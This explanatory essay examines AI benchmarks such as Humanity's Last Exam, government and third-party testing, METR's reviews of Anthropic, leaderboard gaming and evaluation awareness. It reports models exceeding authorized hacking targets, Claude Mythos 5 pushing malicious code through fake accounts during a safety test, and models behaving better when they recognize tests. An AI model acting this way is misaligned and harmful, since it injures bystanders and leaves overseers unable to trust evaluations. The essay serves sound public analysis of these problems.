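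Open problems avoid most of the faults of HLE. They have no answer key that could contain errors, and no existing proof that a model could have memorized. Mathematicians can also check each step of a proof, and a computer checked the one for the Riemann hypothesis. People helped with some of this work, and Alpöge guided Claude's approach, so these results don't show how much a model can do alone. They are still far stronger evidence of research ability than another ten points on HLE would be.

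They don't show how reliable a model is. A model needs to prove a theorem only once, and failed attempts rarely make the news. Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind cite the proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis at the start of their paper on Humanity's First Exam, then show what the same generation of models gets wrong. The top five models got nearly all of the exam's easy questions right on a single try but did noticeably worse when every try had to succeed. All five could solve every family of related questions at least some of the time, so the problem was consistency.

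One of the questions shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word. The researchers wanted tasks that are simple to explain, require no expertise, and make a leading model's failure look absurd. They also required that at least one of five models fail each original question at least once in four attempts. This filter is milder than the one that made HLE's opening scores so low, but it still means that the failure rates don't apply to easy questions in general. Most errors were visual, and giving a model more time to reason helped much less with those than with errors on text.

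Small failure rates matter a lot in long jobs. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only a 54% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake. A human expert makes mistakes too, but usually notices a wrong color on a sign. So the best models do have "expert ability" on some very hard problems, but the phrase is misleading as a description of how they would do an expert's whole job.

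### From ability to alarm

Even real expert ability doesn't by itself make a model dangerous, since most human experts aren't dangerous. The warning to "look out" also depends on assumptions about what people use the model for, who has access to it and what it will try to do.

Anthropic's products show how much access matters. Anthropic says that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but organizations have to apply for access to Mythos. AI Stats lists the June versions of both at 64.5% on HLE. Anthropic restricts only one of them despite the identical scores, so the exam score alone doesn't determine how worried to be about a model.

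The exam also covers little of the knowledge that would make misuse dangerous, since its organizers asked people not to submit questions about weapons. GPT-6 Astra has the lowest HLE score of the four models in the table above, but without its production safeguards it could find unknown flaws in well-defended web browsers and use them to run its own code. OpenAI classified its cybersecurity abilities as "Critical" under the company's safety framework.

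We can't infer a model's aims from its ability either. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible hacking tasks to see whether they would stay within the authorized target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond it 48% of the time, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI was testing its own products, and good behavior in a test doesn't guarantee good behavior elsewhere. But the results show that a more capable model can be less inclined to overstep, at least on this measure. Someone who argues that expert-level AI will pursue harmful aims needs evidence about its aims, in addition to evidence of its ability.

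Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, has accused Roose of underplaying the obstacles to powerful AI, but he was criticizing a different column.

A more modest reading of the headline is that passing the exam wouldn't cause or prove anything dangerous, but would be a sign that AI in general had reached a level where people should pay attention. This is more plausible, and models did become far more capable as their HLE scores rose. But between April and September 2026 the top HLE score barely moved, while models made large gains in mathematics, research tasks and hacking. If "passing" means 90%, errors in the original answer key may keep any model from reaching it without cheating, and a reader who waited for that score before paying attention would have missed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

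## Why measurement matters for policy, and who should do it

Roose's 2024 column was partly about choosing a chatbot, but its larger argument was about government. Without better tests, he wrote, it is hard to know which abilities are improving faster than expected, or which products could do real harm. Regulators who don't know this have to guess or wait for an accident. Nestor Maslej, editor in chief of Stanford University's annual AI Index, told him that the lack of standardized evaluation made it "extremely challenging to systematically compare the limitations and risks" of different models. Roose also agreed with a 2023 Anthropic blog post that "effective A.I. governance depends on our ability to meaningfully evaluate A.I. systems."

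Most of that post explains why evaluating AI is difficult, so the sentence can also support a gloomier conclusion than Roose's, that AI can't be governed well if it still can't be evaluated well.

### What a test score can decide

Phan and colleagues made a similar case for HLE, arguing that it gives scientists and policymakers a common reference point for discussing AI's progress, risks and governance. Advocates began citing it at once. In February 2025, the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, described the exam as the hardest that people could write without help from AI, and asked readers to press Congress to fund alignment research and federal AI testing. But that request would have made as much sense whether the best model had scored 3% or 30%.

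Hendrycks offered a more definite threshold of 50%. Once models score above that, he said, it is safe to say that humans have met their match on this kind of question (McKenna, 2025, *OpenAI's deep research can complete 26% of Humanity's Last Exam*). Models using tools passed that mark in early 2026, but no law or regulation depended on it, and it's hard to see what law or regulation could have. A rising score gives a government a reason to keep monitoring AI, but it doesn't establish whether a particular model is safe to release.

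In August 2026, OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal tests found large advances in coding and hacking, as X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported. OpenAI had already defined a "Critical" level of hacking ability and said what it would do if a model reached it. Roose's policy argument depends more on tests like this, which can settle a decision, than on harder exams. But OpenAI tested its own model and chose its own response, and Roose had complained that AI companies were "grading their own homework".

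### Government testing

Roose wanted governments to build their own testing programs, and he pointed to President Biden's October 2023 executive order as a start. The order required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety test results to the government, but it didn't require them to submit models for approval. It also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop testing guidelines, and NIST became the home of a new US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before release.

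President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the same month that Roose wrote about HLE. The institute stayed open, but in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new job was to test models under voluntary agreements, mainly for national security risks such as hacking and biological weapons, and to assess foreign models. In September 2025 it published an unfavorable evaluation of China's DeepSeek. The findings may well be right, but the center is also supposed to promote American AI, so we can't assume that a government tester is neutral.

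Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It too depends on companies' cooperation, but it has still found behavior that reflects badly on a company's product. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that during one of the institute's tests in July 2026, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the developer into approving it. The institute reported no resulting harm. The episode supports the case for government testing but also shows a risk of it, because the test involved a bystander who hadn't agreed to take part.

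The European Union has gone further than either country. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required companies to evaluate their most powerful general-purpose models, including by trying to provoke bad behavior, and to reduce the risks they find. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to demand access to a model, test it, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice also commit to using outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

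California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but they need not involve any. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company argued for a stronger version of the law. Anthropic has since shared with Congress a draft bill that would override significant parts of state law. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, objected that the draft sets a very high bar for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better.

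Roose's premise that companies don't have to submit a model for testing before release is still mostly true in the United States. European law now requires companies to test their models, although they usually do the testing themselves.

### Outside evaluators

He also asked companies to let third parties examine their models. This remedy has advanced the most, largely through METR, a California nonprofit that tests how well AI models carry out long, difficult tasks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies that build them.

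METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much depends on the terms of the review. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. The company rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. The risk report includes Claude's review of the assessment, though Claude is Anthropic's own model.

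In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could not independently check the evidence Anthropic described. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any passage, but it cut nothing, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments.

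Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also came to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

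If a model is safe mostly because it isn't capable enough to do great damage, someone has to establish an upper limit on its capability. METR (2026) couldn't do this when it tested Claude Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and would have needed more hard tasks. It still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices in open-ended research. That judgment is reasonable, but it relied on past trends and a little information from Anthropic as well as on the tests. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Roose had made much the same complaint about MMLU, a far easier test.

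METR's access has improved since the August report. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic and other companies had also pledged to work with outside evaluators by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. With the fuller access, METR reached a more pointed finding in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

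Readers can't check much of the reasoning, though. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. That may be true, and may even be a good reason for safety. But because of the redactions, the public could see all of METR's shallow review and had to take much of the deeper one on trust.

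Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no. Gyges argues that METR is too small, has no power over Anthropic that Anthropic can't withdraw, and isn't independent. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared building that also hosts some of them. An accountant with ties that close would have to step aside from an audit.

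Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. That standard doesn't obviously cover friendship. Still, METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. METR then prepared an updated review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make. The objection about power is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have government authority. METR can publish its views within the limits of its agreement, but Anthropic can ignore them.

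### Chatbot Arena

One of the promising efforts Roose mentioned was Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard started by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a request, gets answers from two unnamed models and picks the better answer. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains that these votes feed into an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players. On the usual scale, a model rated *d* points above another should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests, or about 64% for a 100-point lead.

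Having visitors vote on answers avoids several faults of the older benchmarks. It doesn't rely on an answer key that could contain errors, and visitors keep supplying new questions. But voters reward answers they like, and they can't always tell whether an answer is correct. Developers can also tune a model to the topics and formats that are popular on the site.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a small group of companies, chiefly Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score they preferred. If a company enters ten identical copies of a model, and each score has a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. If the versions differ, the company gains more, because it also learns which style voters prefer. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the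 best score by around 100 points. The researchers also entered versions of their own models on the real site and found that testing even a few could raise the score.

The site's operators disputed the findings, saying that any developer could test models before release and that one company's choice to submit more versions didn't make the process unfair to the rest. Meta had given critics an example weeks earlier. In April 2025, an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, reached second place. The downloadable version later entered at 32nd. Meta replied that it tries out many variants and had labeled this one experimental. The operators said that Meta hadn't followed the policy as they understood it, and they tightened their rules.

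The leaderboard has since become a company that sells evaluation services to AI developers. It remains a decent guide to which chatbot people enjoy using. It was never much help with the policy questions Roose raised, because visitors' votes don't show whether a model could, for example, break into a power company.

### A Wirecutter for AI

The last remedy he hoped for was a rigorous journalistic publication that would review AI products the way Wirecutter, a review site owned by The New York Times, reviews mattresses and headphones.

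Nothing has clearly filled that role for ordinary buyers, though several organizations do parts of it. Artificial Analysis compares models' scores, prices and speeds, mostly in terms that suit software developers. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates films and games for families, now rates the risks chatbots pose to children, but it has also partnered with OpenAI since 2024. Newspapers and newsletters review big releases, usually after a few days' use.

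AI products may change too fast for a review to stay useful for years, as a good mattress review does. Anthropic released at least three versions of Claude Fable between June and November 2026, so a careful reviewer who spent two months testing the first would have been describing an old product. Reliability takes especially long to test because a reviewer has to repeat the same task many times.

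### Who pays the examiners

A test written by someone other than the developer isn't necessarily independent. Hendrycks has advised both Scale AI, the exam's co-organizer, and Musk's xAI, which has advertised its Grok models' scores on the exam. In response to the concern about money, he says he accepts a one-dollar salary from each company and holds no shares in xAI. That addresses the financial motive, which is the easiest to check. No public evidence suggests that xAI got favorable treatment.

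Scale AI's position is more awkward, because the companies that buy its training data want high scores on a test it helps run. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% nonvoting stake in Scale, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Scale said it would remain independent and wouldn't share other customers' confidential data with Meta. The organizers had finalized the exam's public questions two months before the deal, so Meta's stake can't have influenced the selection.

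HLE's public questions help because anyone who distrusts Scale or Hendrycks can run the exam again or check its answer key, as several groups have. If a test's questions are secret, outsiders have to trust whoever holds them.

Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, shows what can go wrong when an AI company funds a test of its own models. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch didn't disclose the funding until December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model. Some mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about the funding. Epoch said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure, admitted it should have negotiated harder for openness, and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Epoch also kept some problems from OpenAI so it could check the scores itself.

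When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had announced. The gap doesn't prove cheating, because OpenAI had used a different version of the model, more computing power and an earlier set of problems. But a buyer who relied on the announcement would have expected more than the product delivered, and only someone with access to the problems and no model to sell could have shown this gap.

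### If ability isn't what sets the pace

All of these remedies are based on the assumption that a government can learn something important about a model's effects from its abilities. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed at which people and organizations change will matter more for how AI transforms society. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, so a health minister couldn't tell from a higher benchmark score when patients will benefit.

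Even a direct test of the relevant skill can mislead. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), gives the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in its developer's validation but did much worse in hospitals.

This is a strong objection to using HLE scores to forecast jobs or economic growth, but it applies less to misuse. A hospital needs new procedures, trained staff and legal approval before it can rely on a model, while a criminal using one to hack the hospital's computers needs none of these. Once a model can help with hacking, or perhaps with biological weapons, a government may have little time before the first serious harm, so early tests are very useful.

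Kapoor and colleagues don't want less measurement either. They plan regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research, because most existing tests of AI research ability use tasks whose success is easy to verify. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced. They also plan to measure AI's benefits and harms after people adopt it. Roose's column was about testing models, but a government that followed Kapoor and colleagues' advice would also have to study workplaces, hospitals and courts.

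### When models notice the test

The other objection applies even to well-designed safety tests. Models increasingly generate text identifying a situation as a possible test. If a model behaves better in situations it identifies this way, its test results will make it look safer than it is in ordinary use.

In a hypothetical case, a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary tasks but in only 1% of those it takes for tests. If it recognizes 80% of the tests, testers will see it misbehave 2.8% of the time (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%), less than a third of the true rate. They can't correct the figure without knowing how often the model recognized a test, and its output may not show this. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. XenoSpectrum reports that the UK institute and Anthropic have disagreed about whether newer models behaved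 better because of improved training or because they recognized the test.

Testing is still useful despite this objection, because dangerous behavior during a test is a real finding. Good behavior needs supporting evidence from elsewhere, and the natural place to look is ordinary use, where the model has less reason to suspect a test. Evaluators can study records of what models did in real work and how the company trained them. The companies own those records, so outsiders can examine them only if a company agrees or a law requires it.
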